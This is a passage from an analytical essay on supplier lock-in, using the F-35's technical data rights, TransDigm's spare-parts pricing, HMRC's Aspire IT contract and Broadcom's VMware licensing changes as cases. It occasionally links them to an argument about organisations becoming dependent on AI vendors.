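The cost of the missing data is harder to estimate. Between 2018 and 2020, the estimate for the part of the sustainment budget that includes much of the contractors' support work rose by $68 billion, or 61 per cent. Officials attributed the increase to continued reliance on contractor labour. But a government with a full set of drawings would still have had to pay its own mechanics, so the missing data may account for much less than $68 billion.

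### Trying to buy the data later

Later programme heads tried to recover the data rights that the first contract had given away. Fick tied a proposed multibillion-dollar support contract to a demand for data. Bloomberg's *F-35 Spare Parts Funding at Risk as Pentagon Seeks Data Rights* reported that a House panel planned to withhold half of the next year's money for spare parts until the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on a sale of data rights. According to Aviation Week's *Lockheed And Pentagon Joust Over Lucrative F-35 Data Rights*, a legal dispute between the two over intellectual property also delayed by two and a half years a system needed for the aircraft's operational testing.

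In April 2022 Fick told Congress that the data the services needed to catalogue and stock parts would cost about half a billion dollars, as Defense Daily reported. That sum is less than 0.1 per cent of the aircraft's lifetime sustainment cost, but it would not have covered everything needed for repairs. Fick said the obstacle was getting the data delivered. Lockheed told Breaking Defense (2022) that it provided all the data rights its contracts required. The company said that it and its suppliers had submitted proposals between December 2020 and July 2021 and were waiting for the government's answer.

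In 2014 GAO recommended that the department work out which data it already had rights to, what else it needed and what that would cost. The programme released an intellectual property strategy in July 2025, but in June 2026 GAO still considered that its recommendation had not been fully carried out.

Lockheed's bargaining position also shows in its performance bonuses. From 2020 to 2023 the programme office paid it more than $114 million, out of about $269 million on offer, to improve the supply of parts and the share of time that aircraft could perform all their missions, but the results generally stagnated or got worse. The readiness targets were well below what the services required. Officials told GAO that this was partly because the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations". They also cited the differing needs of the services and foreign partners, and pressure to sign the contract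 on time. In 19 of 39 readiness assessments, the two sides adjusted the result for causes outside Lockheed's control, which moved it into a higher bonus band. GAO found that the adjustments appeared to follow the contract.

This is fairly direct evidence for steps 3 and 4, in which bargaining power shifts to the supplier and the buyer puts up with worse service. When the DOD Inspector General recommended changing the contract's targets to match the services' requirements, the department replied that it could not do so without lengthy negotiations. But dependence does not always lead to poor service. Pratt & Whitney, the prime contractor for the F-35's engine, has met its sustainment targets since 2022.

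### Where the F-35 stands in late 2026

Congress has ordered the Air Force and the Navy to take over managing F-35 sustainment from the joint programme office by 1 October 2027. This moves responsibility within the government and does not settle how much of the work contractors will do. Contractors lead seven of the twelve areas of sustainment. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the Pentagon aimed to move five of those seven to the services by the end of 2028, more than a year after the deadline. Engineering will stay with the joint office until the programme matures, and the plan for supplying parts was still unfinished. Officials expect to move parts supply to a new funding system no earlier than October 2028.

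American F-35s were able to fly at least one of their missions 67 per cent of the time in fiscal year 2021, but only 44 per cent of the time by 2025. Air Force officials blamed the latest drop on scarce parts, corrosion work and new aircraft that arrived with unfinished software. The joint office's recovery plan needs $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. GAO considers the plan a positive step but says it does not address the long-standing problem of access to technical data.

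On 22 October 2026 the department and Lockheed announced a ten-year framework for at least 850 more American aircraft. It also covers sustainment of the worldwide fleet, and Lockheed will invest at least $7 billion of its own money in the programme, according to *Pentagon Finalizes 10-Year F-35 Deal With Lockheed Martin* (2026). Congress must still approve and fund the framework, as Scanlon (2026) notes in *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*. A large aircraft order is one of the few things the government can still offer in exchange for data. The F/A-18 office bought a product-level data package with its last batch of aircraft, and officials told GAO that the options for obtaining data narrow once production ends.

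### Five weapon programmes

GAO's 2025 study covered the F/A-18, the F-35, the Stryker, the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship and the Virginia-class submarine. GAO read contracts and planning documents and interviewed programme offices and maintenance crews. It chose systems with known data problems, so the study cannot show how common such problems are. All five programmes used contracts awarded without competition for some of their maintenance, and officials said this could raise costs and delay repairs.

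For more than a decade, F/A-18 maintainers have tried and failed to buy the data rights for certain radio-frequency cables from the only firm that can make them. They considered copying the part or stocking up on spares but decided both would cost too much, so they now take cables from grounded aircraft. Submarine crews also take parts from other boats when a manufacturer delivers late. On a Littoral Combat Ship, a repair firm would not replace a broken crane motor unless the manufacturer was present, so the ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

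In an earlier Defense Department survey of more than 200 programmes, half of those that responded said that gaps in data or rights had hindered competitive purchasing or doing their own maintenance. Nearly half said that a supplier's proposed price for data or rights was not fair and reasonable. These answers come from buyers, who have an interest in calling prices unfair, and they do not measure how much the missing data cost.

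GAO also found a gap in the law. The government has unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except for "detailed manufacturing or process data", which covers the steps a maker follows to produce an item. Major repairs can involve some of the same steps, so a depot rebuilding a worn component may need instructions that count as both maintenance and manufacturing data. The contractor can then argue that the exception applies. Defense Department specialists told GAO that this overlap is not unusual. GAO suggested that Congress clarify how the law treats such data.

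### What one supplier charged for spare parts

Buyers cannot easily judge the price of a part that only one company makes, because there is no competing price to compare it with and usually only the maker knows its costs. The Defense Department's Inspector General obtained cost figures for two audits of TransDigm, which makes aircraft components and is often the only source for them. The first audit, published in 2019, covered 47 parts that the department had bought under 113 contracts between January 2015 and January 2017. The auditors treated any profit above 15 per cent as excessive. By that standard, TransDigm had made $16.1 million in excess profit on 46 of the parts, which it sold for $26.2 million. The department had paid more than two and a half times what the auditors considered reasonable for those parts. TransDigm later refunded the $16.1 million.

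The second audit, in 2021, found at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 105 of the 107 parts it examined. TransDigm disputed the auditors' method. The officials who bought the parts covered by the first audit had followed the rules. Most of the contracts were too small for the law to require certified cost figures, so officials often compared new prices with earlier ones, which could also have been too high.

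The audits measure something close to *s*/*T* in the previous section's formula, a premium the mainframe studies could not observe. But they cover a single company that had already attracted complaints from members of Congress, so they do not give a typical markup. Missing data was probably not the only reason for the high prices. A new maker would also have to get its version approved for military aircraft, which may not be worthwhile for a part that sells in small numbers.

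### The contractors' case

Manufacturers reply that the data is the product of their own investment. Suppose a firm spends $20 million designing a pump that costs $10,000 to make, and expects to sell 1,000 of them. To break even, it has to charge $30,000 per pump. If the government gave the drawings to a competitor, the competitor could sell the pump for little more than $10,000, and the first firm would lose most of what it had spent. Firms that expected this would invest less in new designs or stay out of defence work. A price far above production cost is therefore not always a sign of exploitation.

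Government officials accept part of this argument. They told GAO that some contractors refuse to bid over worries about their intellectual property, and that F-35 suppliers fear losing their competitive edge if they share what they know. The argument is strongest for parts that a firm developed with its own money and also sells to civilian customers. It is much weaker where taxpayers paid for the design, and it does little to justify withholding part numbers from mechanics or putting the wrong restrictions on documents.

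The F/A-18 office compromised when it bought its data package. The government can share some of the data with anyone. For a second category, the manufacturer gets the first chance to do work involving new or safety-critical parts, and the government can go to other firms if it declines. A few officials can consult the 20 most sensitive specifications when they need to. The manufacturer keeps some of its repair business but can no longer block a repair by refusing to do it.

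### Repair legislation

In July 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy introduced the Warrior Right to Repair Act, which would have required contractors to give the military fair and reasonable access to the parts, tools and information it needs for repairs. The House and the Senate both included repair provisions in their versions of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2026. Industry groups objected that the provisions would expose companies' intellectual property and discourage investment. Negotiators dropped the provisions when they combined the two bills, and the act became law in December 2025.

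The act did include a narrower measure for the F-35, which requires official stock numbers for the government-owned spare parts that the aircraft's users share. This should make the parts easier to track and reorder, but it does not give anyone the right to make or repair them. As of September 2026, GAO had found no action by Congress on manufacturing data. The Defense Department was still revising its guidance for programmes that failed to buy enough data at the start, and expected to publish it in July 2027.

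*Lessons learned from F-35* (Montalbano, 2024) reports that the Air Force has changed its policy and now intends to buy the intellectual property rights to the weapon systems it purchases in the future. The change will help less with the F-35, for which the Air Force still has to negotiate with the companies that hold the data.

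## Integration and lost in-house skill: the UK tax authority's IT contracts

Britain's tax authority generally kept the rights to its computer systems, unlike the F-35's buyers, who lacked the aircraft's drawings and software code. But for years it had too few people who understood the systems well enough to challenge the firms that ran them. In 2004 it changed its main supplier in six months without major disruption. Leaving the next supplier was much harder. The authority took the first step in 2012 and, by 2016, was planning to finish in 2020.

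### Two suppliers in the 1990s

The authority was then the Inland Revenue, which merged with HM Customs and Excise in 2005 to form HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). In 1994 it gave EDS, an American computer services company, a ten-year contract to run its tax systems and develop new ones. The department valued the contract at £1 billion but spent £2.5 billion, according to *ASPIRE* (2006), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. The first figure did not allow for inflation or growth, and the auditors attributed most of the increase to the department's rising demand for IT.

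The consulting firm Accenture had a separate contract from 1995 for the system that holds National Insurance records, which determine people's rights to a state pension. The contract was much smaller than EDS's, at about £200 million, but more profitable. Accenture's annual margin after 2000 was between 26 and 40 per cent, while EDS's ranged from 13.5 to 26.5 per cent.

### How the department attracted rival bids

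The department began planning for the end of the EDS contract in 1998, six years ahead. Other firms showed little interest because they saw little chance of beating an established supplier. A newcomer would also have to recover the cost of taking over, which EDS would not. The department therefore promised to pay the extra costs that only a newcomer would face, and to leave them out when it compared bids. This is close to the policy of ignoring switching costs that Cabral and Greenstein analysed. The promise was an important factor in the decision by Capgemini, a French IT company, to compete. The department also paid £8.6 million towards the cost of bidding.

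Capgemini's final bid was £2.83 billion over ten years, and the joint bid from EDS and Accenture was £2.80 billion. Both were more than a fifth below the department's own estimate of the cost. The department chose Capgemini because it judged the technical offer considerably better. The low price does not prove that the department got a bargain, because Capgemini's bid had higher margins on new projects than on running existing systems. The company therefore stood to gain if the department later ordered more projects, which it did.

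The move cost the department £47.5 million. It paid £37.6 million to Capgemini and £5.7 million to EDS and Accenture, and spent the rest on its own staff, consultants and support from another department. EDS had estimated that it would need £4.4 million to start the new contract itself, so the switching cost was about £43 million. Over ten years that is £4.3 million a year, or 1.5 per cent of Capgemini's price. By the earlier formula, an incumbent could have charged only about that much more than an equally good rival. But this figure leaves out the risk that a failed changeover would interrupt tax collection, which the department might have paid a great deal to avoid.

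The department could have paid less for the move itself. It settled which of Capgemini's costs it would cover only after signing the contract, when it no longer had another bidder to turn to. The payments included a profit margin of 15.5 per cent. The auditors recommended that other departments negotiate these terms while firms are still competing.

### Why the knowledge moved in 2004

Capgemini could take over quickly because it took on most of the people who already did the work. British employment law protects staff whose work passes to a new employer, and 2,811 (96 per cent) of EDS's 2,928 staff on the contract moved to Capgemini. Of the 280 people whom the department and Capgemini considered essential, 224 moved. Capgemini held roadshows to persuade them, and EDS agreed to cover a £65 million shortfall in their pensions. Capgemini also took over 219 of EDS's 226 subcontracts.

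In 2002 the department had negotiated exit clauses that obliged EDS to support and inform any successor, and EDS also wanted to protect its reputation. Otherwise it might have been slow to help, having just lost its contract. During the changeover, nobody could leave EDS's team until Capgemini confirmed that it had cover. Some staff who chose not to transfer remained available to Capgemini for up to a year.

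The National Insurance system was harder to move, although the buyer and the incoming supplier were the same. The department had to agree exit procedures with Accenture before it could share key information, and its own staff knew little about the technology. Accenture's employees were less willing to transfer. The department also paid £14 million for the right to keep using the system, because Accenture owned the intellectual property. Capgemini and its partner Fujitsu had trouble when they first tried to put the system on new equipment, and Capgemini kept Accenture on as a subcontractor. The system was not fully operational until November 2005, though the service continued throughout and the move stayed within its £16.2 million budget.

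The two moves differed in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered. Accenture's system needed new hardware and a new database as well as a new supplier. Still, the transfer of staff and the terms the department had negotiated two years earlier clearly made it much easier to leave EDS. A buyer that switches from one company's AI model to another's has no equivalent of the staff transfer, because the new company does not take over the old model. The buyer has to depend on its own records and on what its own staff know about the work.

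In 2004 the know-how passed from one contractor to another, so the department was no better able to do the work itself. Of the 15 officials who had worked on the purchase, only one was still in post soon after the contract was awarded. The department also planned to cut its share of the combined IT team from 30 per cent to closer to 20 per cent.

### How £4.1 billion became £10.4 billion

The contract with Capgemini, known as Aspire, began in July 2004. In its first year the department spent £539 million rather than the £384 million it had expected, mainly because it ordered far more project work than planned. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) estimated what HMRC would have spent by June 2017, after a three-year extension. The figures are in 2013–14 prices, so they are not directly comparable with the original bids.

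| Part of the total | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Amount used in evaluating Capgemini's bid | 4.1 |
| Merging the IT of the Inland Revenue and Customs | 1.0 |
| More changes to systems and a wider range of services | 3.0 |
| Three-year extension | 2.3 |
| Expected total | 10.4 |

The £6.3 billion increase shows how much work one supplier gained after the only competition. It does not measure overcharging, because HMRC received more services for longer. HMRC did not open any significant part of the contract to competition after 2004. Hodge (2014), then chair of the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, said in the statement *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* that HMRC had spent £5 billion without first checking whether other providers could offer a better deal.

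HMRC gave several reasons, including technical constraints, restrictions in the contract and the need to respond quickly to new tax laws. All of these favour the supplier that already runs the systems. Suppose a department needs one new module a year for ten years. The incumbent charges £12 million for each, while an outsider would charge £10 million plus £3 million to connect the module to the incumbent's systems. The incumbent is £1 million cheaper each time, so an official who compares only the two prices will always choose it. But if each purchase also adds £4 million to the eventual cost of changing supplier, the department saves £10 million over the decade while adding £40 million to that cost.

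Aspire is a clearer example than the F-35 of step 1 in the argument about AI, in which good work leads to deeper use. HMRC expanded the contract while it was running well. But much of the growth would have happened under any competent supplier, because Parliament kept changing the tax system and two departments had merged.

### Giving up rights to meet a budget

HMRC's contract originally let it compare Capgemini's prices with those of other firms, take services elsewhere, and share any profit above an agreed level. HMRC gave up many of these safeguards between 2007 and 2009, when it needed savings to stay within its budget. According to *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), the record of a Public Accounts Committee hearing, in 2007 HMRC gave up the right to withdraw services and buy them from others, and agreed to extend the contract to 2017 although it still had seven years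 to run. In 2009 it agreed not to compare prices until 2011 and gave up its right to a share of the profits.

Hodge told the hearing that these concessions included £55 million that HMRC had given away. Andrew Levitt, who ran the contract for Capgemini, replied that the £55 million was part of a wider deal that saved HMRC £750 million. He added that the company could offer savings when HMRC asked for them, and that "over time we are able to recover that cost in some way".

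Both sides could therefore gain from these agreements in the short run. HMRC met that year's budget, and Capgemini got a longer contract and faced less competition. The cost fell mainly on HMRC in later years, when other officials would be in charge. The problem that Farrell and Klemperer describe can thus arise in the middle of a contract as well as at the start. Since 2012 HMRC has negotiated some of the rights back.

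### How much HMRC overpaid

By March 2014 the main suppliers had earned £1.2 billion in profit, or 16 per cent of the £7.9 billion HMRC had paid. Campaign4Change's *Aspire* (2016), a post on a campaign blog, gives the original projections as a profit of £500 million and a margin of 12.3 per cent. At that margin, the suppliers would have made about £970 million on the same payments, so roughly two-thirds of the profit above the projection came from the extra work and a third from the higher margin.

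Capgemini's margin was about 10 per cent in the first year, below its target. The rise to an average of 16 per cent fits the pattern of a low opening price followed by higher ones, but a change in the mix of work could also explain it. The two figures also may not cover exactly the same firms. Both HMRC and Capgemini considered the overall margin normal for the industry, and it was far below what TransDigm earned on the spare parts that the Pentagon's auditors examined.

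But a supplier that faces no competition can be expensive without being especially profitable, because nobody forces it to work efficiently. Campaign4Change reports that a server cost £30,000 a year to run under Aspire, compared with £6,000 if HMRC ran it and as little as £4,000 on the open market. Across about 4,000 servers, the difference between the Aspire and HMRC figures would come to £96 million a year. That probably overstates the waste, because the comparison may not allow for differences in security and reliability.

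Mark Dearnley, then in charge of HMRC's IT, told the committee that HMRC used on average only 6.7 per cent of its servers' capacity, when it should have been using 30 to 40 per cent. Some spare capacity was necessary because millions of people file their tax returns in January, and security rules kept some systems apart. Dearnley blamed the rest on how the suppliers and HMRC had designed and run the service.

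The National Audit Office also found, from HMRC's own price comparisons, that HMRC had paid above market rates. HMRC used those comparisons in negotiations and estimated that it had saved £750 million by March 2014. The comparisons therefore had some effect even without a rival bidder, but Capgemini still had a say in whether the price fell.

### What the contract delivered

HMRC collected about £500 billion of tax a year through systems that seldom failed. In 2007–08, the average employee lost 45.6 hours of work because IT was unavailable. By 2013–14, this had fallen to about 6.5 hours. HMRC and Capgemini had introduced 95 per cent of major projects since April 2008 without a serious incident. HMRC's operating costs fell by 30 per cent between 2006–07 and 2013–14, partly because more people filed their returns online and computers did more of the processing.

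Aspire's suppliers contributed to all this, but HMRC never assessed the value of the contract as a whole, and the record can't show how another supplier would have done with the same money. Some of the stability also came from modernising less. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) describes the systems as "stable but expensive" and says that the contract had contributed to HMRC's technology becoming out of date.

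For the first several years, then, HMRC may simply have been a satisfied customer that paid too much. The evidence of lock-in is stronger from 2011, when HMRC accepted that Aspire was no longer suitable for getting value for money. From then on it wanted different arrangements but had great difficulty getting them.

### Too few people to check the work

A buyer needs technical staff to specify a system, judge what it should cost and check the result, and it can hardly take the work back without them. HMRC had about 1,500 IT staff in 2014, but only 95 of them worked on Aspire, alongside roughly 4,000 people from the suppliers. Lin Homer, then HMRC's most senior official, told the committee that with a big ten-year contract "you kind of gave it away and said, 'Do it for me.'" The Aspire contract did not require the suppliers to give HMRC all the detailed data on how the service worked.

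The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had relied too much on its suppliers' technical skill between 2004 and 2012, which had limited its ability to manage the contract commercially. One sign of this was that HMRC and Capgemini changed the agreed scope, timetable or budget of more than 80 per cent of projects. Many of these changes reduced risk, but the auditors thought that there were more than normal and that their number made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account.

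In 2006 the same auditors had recorded that the department had enough IT expertise to evaluate its supplier's proposals. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, unless the loss of skill was easy to miss while the service ran smoothly. A department may not notice that it has too few people who can question a supplier until it needs them, and in the meantime the smaller in-house team looks like a saving.

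HMRC kept some in-house skill. When Customs joined the Inland Revenue, the new department retained about 300 civil servants who ran some of the Customs systems. Dearnley told the committee that systems run by civil servants brought in 34 per cent of all tax. HMRC staff had also built an online service for renewing tax credits in eight weeks, and about 400,000 people had used it. HMRC could evidently still run important systems where it had kept the staff, which makes it less likely that tax computing is too difficult for a government to do itself. But this evidence comes from one department, and these systems may have been easier to run than those in Aspire.

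### The first attempt to break up Aspire

In 2010 the Cabinet Office, which sets policy on government purchasing, announced that long contracts with one main supplier did not give the best value. In January 2012 Capgemini agreed in principle that HMRC could take over the contracts with Capgemini's two main subcontractors, Accenture and Fujitsu, but the change took three years to put into effect. By July 2014 HMRC had held competitions for only 14 contracts outside Aspire, worth 3 per cent of Aspire's annual cost.

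At the hearing in October 2014, Dearnley said that HMRC had no plans to extend Aspire beyond June 2017. The Public Accounts Committee was sceptical, and said HMRC appeared "overly complacent" about the scale of the change when it announced its findings in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published* (2015).

The Cabinet Office generally opposed contract extensions but kept one as a fallback for Aspire. CIO's *HMRC not ready to replace £10bn Aspire contract, MPs warn* reported that Liam Maxwell, the government's chief technology officer, was prepared to extend the contract if he was not convinced that HMRC was ready. The Public Accounts Committee's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2015) records a second hearing at which an MP quoted Maxwell as calling this the contingency plan. The committee warned that an extension could be costly, but also that a failure to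 collect taxes efficiently would "create havoc with the public finances". That would be a much greater loss than a few more years of high prices.

This reasoning is sound, but it weakens the buyer's position. HMRC depended critically on Aspire, and Capgemini could see that the government would probably extend the contract rather than risk disrupting tax collection, whatever its general policy on extensions.

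### How another department's extension helped Capgemini

In December 2014 HMRC and Capgemini reached a non-binding agreement to end all Aspire services by June 2017. HMRC would take some work in-house before then and hold competitions for the rest. Two months later, as the two sides were turning this into a contract, the Department for Work and Pensions announced it would extend an IT contract with its own main supplier. Capgemini argued that the government had changed its position and that the December deal was no longer balanced. It now wanted extensions for some services in return for handing over others early.

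HMRC's plans changed considerably over the following year. The last column gives the expected savings minus costs, in present value.

| HMRC's plan | Services to extend | Supplier staff to bring in-house | Net benefit (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | None | 3,100 | 372 |
| May 2015 | Three, for one to three years | 3,100 | 492 |
| November 2015 | Six, for three years | Far fewer | 233 to 374 |

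HMRC later raised its estimate for the May plan to £565 million, so the final plan was worth 30 to 60 per cent less. Most of the difference was the profit and overheads that HMRC would keep paying suppliers. HMRC did not invite competing bids for the extensions, because it had negotiated them as part of a larger package.

Capgemini's stronger position explains only part of this change. Ministers approved the first transfer of staff in July 2015 but asked HMRC for different options for the rest. That autumn, the Treasury also required HMRC to save £717 million a year by 2020 and collect about £1 billion in additional tax, through projects that depended on the existing systems. HMRC judged that a slower exit was safer and worth the lower return. It may have been right. The National Audit Office was preparing a factual account for Parliament and did not evaluate the choice.

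### The cost of taking the work back

By March 2016, HMRC had announced agreements under which it would bring eight of the services provided by Capgemini and Fujitsu in-house before June 2017 and hold competitions for five others. Five more, including the development and maintenance of old business applications, would stay with the two companies until 2020. HMRC had not yet announced how it would leave Accenture, and it planned to decide in 2017–18 what should follow in 2020.

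HMRC expected the whole programme to cost up to £700 million, nearly 15 times what it had spent on the move in 2004. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because in 2004 one company took over from another and kept most of the staff, whereas HMRC was now dividing up a larger service and taking part of it back. The £700 million also included a generous allowance for overruns and about £100 million to move data, which would be needed only if another project failed.

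Even so, HMRC expected to save about £200 million a year by 2020–21, so the programme would pay for itself in a few years. By the definition of lock-in given at the start, the advantage of leaving was greater than the switching cost. HMRC rejected a plain extension of up to five years as poor value. The delay in leaving came mainly from the risk to tax collection, the need for Capgemini's agreement to an early exit, and a shortage of people who could run the systems.

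Most of the people with that knowledge worked for the suppliers. In December 2015 the first 228 supplier staff and contractors moved to a company HMRC had set up to employ them. HMRC chose this arrangement because Capgemini's staff usually had higher basic pay and smaller pensions than civil servants, and it did not want to set a precedent for the rest of government. It also judged that the staff's knowledge of the old systems made them attractive to other employers and difficult to replace. By June 2016 HMRC had filled 18 of 20 senior IT posts, but it estimated that its IT workforce still lacked a quarter of the skills it needed.

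## Raising the price on customers who cannot leave: VMware and other dominant software

HMRC's main suppliers became more profitable over a decade in which the work, the contract and the department also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from bargaining power. The 2023 sale of the software company VMware is a better test because its new owner changed the prices and terms within months, while customers kept running the same software on the same machines.

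### What the software does and why it is hard to remove

VMware's main product, vSphere, divides one physical server into many virtual machines, each of which acts as a separate computer with its own operating system. This lets a company do with a few servers what used to take dozens. vSphere can also move a running virtual machine to another server, and restart it elsewhere if its server fails. Before Broadcom's takeover, VMware had about 350,000 customers and more than half of the server virtualisation market, according to figures from the technology news site The Register, repeated in *VMware by Broadcom* (Born, 2026).

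The cost of leaving VMware comes mostly from what surrounds a company's programs. The programs themselves rarely have to be rewritten, unlike those of federal agencies that changed mainframes. But staff have set up backup, disaster recovery, networks and security tools to work with VMware, and know how to run them that way. To switch, they have to convert and test each virtual machine, schedule downtime for it, and run both systems until the move is finished. The research firm Gartner has estimated that a company with 2,000 or more virtual machines would need 18 to 48 months.

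In *VMware Price Hike Fears Are 'Settling Down' In AI Era* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Giardina, chief technology officer of a firm that sells VMware services, gave two reasons why customers stay with VMware. He said that so many other products connect to it that sometimes customers "simply can't walk away", and that rival products have only a fifth of the features. Giardina has an interest in making both claims. The connections are a switching cost, but a customer who stays for the features is not locked in.

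### What Broadcom changed

Broadcom, an American chip and software company, completed its purchase of VMware in November 2023 for about $61 billion. Until then many customers had perpetual licences, which meant they paid once to use the software indefinitely and then a smaller annual fee for support and updates. Broadcom stopped selling these licences and offered only subscriptions. It also merged many products into a few bundles, the largest of which, VMware Cloud Foundation, adds storage, networking and management software. A customer who only wanted to run virtual machines could end up paying for the whole bundle.

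Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, answered early complaints by saying that VMware had begun moving to subscriptions in 2018 and that customers could keep using their perpetual licences, according to PYMNTS's *EU Launches Probe into Broadcom's VMware Tactics*. But a licence is worth much less without support, because its owner may no longer get fixes for newly discovered security flaws. Broadcom could therefore leave the licences in place and still have strong leverage over their owners.

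The change also makes the reported price rises hard to interpret. Suppose a company paid £1 million for perpetual licences and £200,000 a year for support, and a subscription now costs it £1 million a year. Its annual bill has risen fivefold. But if it had expected to use the licences for ten years, spreading their price over that time brings the old cost to £300,000 a year, and the subscription costs a little over three times as much. The subscription may also include products that the company did not have before and may not want.

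### AT&T and Tesco

The American telecoms company AT&T sued Broadcom in New York in August 2024. AT&T said its contract gave it an option to renew support for its perpetual licences, but that Broadcom would honour the option only if AT&T also bought subscriptions. In an email that became part of the case, an AT&T executive put the proposed increase at 1,050 per cent in a single year. Broadcom answered that the contract allowed it to withdraw products from sale. They settled that November without publishing the terms, so the court never decided who was right.

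Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, made a similar claim in the High Court in 2025, seeking at least £100 million from Broadcom and the reseller Computacenter. Tesco says it bought perpetual licences in 2021 with an option to extend support, and that Broadcom has refused to provide that support. It also says that VMware software runs about 40,000 of its server workloads, including some that connect to its tills, and that losing support could disrupt the supply of food to its shops. If so, Tesco is critically dependent on the software as well as locked in.

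Both companies alleged that Broadcom had broken a written promise, which is a more serious charge than hold-up. But if Broadcom's reading of AT&T's contract was correct, this was an ordinary hold-up, and the option protected AT&T less than the company had thought. Either way, AT&T had little choice but to go to court, because it could not move 75,000 virtual machines in a month.

### The complaint to the European Commission

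Many smaller European cloud companies built their services on VMware and rented them out to customers. Their trade association, Cloud Infrastructure Services Providers in Europe (CISPE), alleges that Broadcom ended contracts at very short notice, imposed long commitments and raised some costs more than tenfold (digiworld.news, *CISPE challenges European Commission's approval of VMware acquisition*). CISPE also says Broadcom signalled in January 2026 that it was closing the European programme through which these companies sold VMware products (Foo, Reuters, 2026). According to CISPE, about 20 of 1,000 European sellers remain (El Español, *La Justicia europea denuncia la "conducta hostil" de Broadcom*, 2026).

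Broadcom strongly disagrees with the allegations. It says that CISPE is funded by the largest cloud companies, which compete with services built on VMware, and that Broadcom is investing significantly in its European partners. Microsoft and Amazon are associate members of CISPE. However, four associations from Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands joined the complaint in July 2026. *Five cloud business groups urge EU interim measures against Broadcom* (Foo, 2026) describes the Belgian one as an association of digital business users. CISPE and the four associations asked the Commission to suspend some of Broadcom's practices immediately and secure a transition period of at least three years.

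In February 2026 the Commission demanded documents from Broadcom about alleged bundling, abusive prices, limits on interoperability and unfair contract terms. It has not found that Broadcom broke the law. Macfarlanes' *Broadcom/VMware* explains that the EU's General Court refused in August to suspend the demand but has not yet ruled on Broadcom's request to annul it. In a separate case, CISPE is challenging the Commission's approval of the takeover, and the court has withheld from Broadcom the names of cloud companies that support the challenge because of the risk of reprisals. That ruling does not settle whether the prices were abusive, but it suggests that some dissatisfied customers may be keeping quiet.

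The Commission had examined the takeover in depth before approving it with conditions in July 2023. FedScoop's *EU to probe Broadcom's $61B acquisition of VMware* reports that the Commission's stated concerns at the start were mainly about rival makers of network and storage hardware that has to work with VMware, though it also planned to look at bundling. CISPE argues that the Commission never considered whether Broadcom would raise prices for existing customers.

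### How many customers left

Born cites The Register's view that Broadcom has all but admitted it is interested in only 10,000 to 30,000 of VMware's original customers, those large enough to need the full bundle. Nutanix, a competitor, gains hundreds of former VMware customers every quarter. Even 900 a quarter would total only about 10,000 between the takeover and the summer of 2026, or 3 per cent of the original customers. Others have moved to Red Hat, HPE or free software such as Proxmox, so the full figure must be higher. But Network World's *VMware by Broadcom* (2026) said in September that analysts were not reporting widespread migrations.

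In a survey conducted between December 2025 and February 2026, nine out of ten VMware users said that higher licence costs were forcing them to consider alternatives. The survey had 269 respondents, according to ServerNews' *Девять из десяти клиентов VMware задумались об уходе из-за высоких цен* (2026). Rimini Street, which sponsored it, sells support to VMware users who do not want to buy it from Broadcom. Considering an alternative is also very different from leaving, and some news headlines blurred the two. Operational complexity was a top barrier to migration, according to an Ars Technica report reposted in Slashdot's *Licensing Costs Driving 90% of VMware Users To Explore Options, Survey Finds* (2026).

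It is too early to know how many customers will leave. Many signed three-year contracts shortly before the takeover because they knew how Broadcom had treated customers of other companies it bought. Those contracts began to expire around 22 November 2026. Many cloud companies' contracts end in March 2027, and support for version 8 of the main bundle ends that October. Customers who are preparing to leave may not appear in any count until these dates have passed.

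### What Broadcom earned

CISPE (2025) bases part of its court case on Tan's public promise to raise VMware's annual profit before interest, tax and depreciation from $4.7–5 billion to $8.5 billion within three years. The market was growing by 5 to 8 per cent a year, and growth of 8 per cent would have brought profit to about $6 billion. CISPE argues that the rest could only come from steep price rises and forced bundling.

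The promised increase in profit does not prove bargaining power, because a company can also increase its profit by cutting costs. Tan told investors in December 2024 that VMware was spending $1.2 billion a quarter, down from more than $2.4 billion before the takeover. That saves nearly $5 billion a year, more than the whole promised increase. Revenue is better evidence of bargaining power. Broadcom reported about $27 billion from infrastructure software in the year to November 2025, 26 per cent more than in the previous year. This includes older products from other acquisitions, but VMware is the largest part. It was not attracting many new customers, so higher prices and larger bundles probably explain most of the growth.

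This is good evidence for step 4 of the argument about AI, in which suppliers use their power against the buyer's interest. It doesn't show how much the typical customer overpaid, because the best-known figures come from companies in dispute with Broadcom.

### Why a change of owner matters

A supplier can lose many customers and still gain from a price rise, because switching costs vary. Suppose a software company has ten customers and a rival charges £1 million a year. Spread over the time they need the software, switching would cost five of the customers £500,000 a year each and the other five £3 million a year each. If the company charges £1.5 million a year, it keeps all ten and takes in £15 million. If it raises the price to £4 million, it loses the first five but takes in £20 million.

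The higher price will also deter new buyers, who can see how existing customers were treated. If the company loses £6 million a year in sales as a result, its income falls to £14 million and it would do better to charge £1.5 million. The better price therefore depends on how much the company wants new customers. VMware had grown by selling to organisations of every size through thousands of resellers, so it needed their goodwill. A new owner that intends to concentrate on the largest customers would lose much less by raising the price.

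When a software company is sold, its written contracts pass to the new owner, but customers often rely on expectations that are not in the contract, such as a reasonable price at the next renewal. Those expectations were based on the old owner's plans and character, and the new owner may not meet them. Customers of an AI company would face the same risk if another firm bought it, even if the model did not change.

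A takeover also undermines the argument that low initial prices compensate buyers for high later ones. When customers first chose VMware, the vendors competing for their business could not have offered a discount to reflect prices that only a different owner would charge. Broadcom later paid for the chance to earn more from these customers, but the money went to VMware's shareholders rather than to the customers.

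CISPE adds that Broadcom borrowed $28.4 billion for the purchase and took on about $8 billion of VMware's debt, which gave it a reason to raise cash quickly. Debt can make an owner value immediate cash over goodwill that would bring in revenue years later, though it does not make customers willing to pay more to avoid switching.

### Reputation, contracts and rivals as limits

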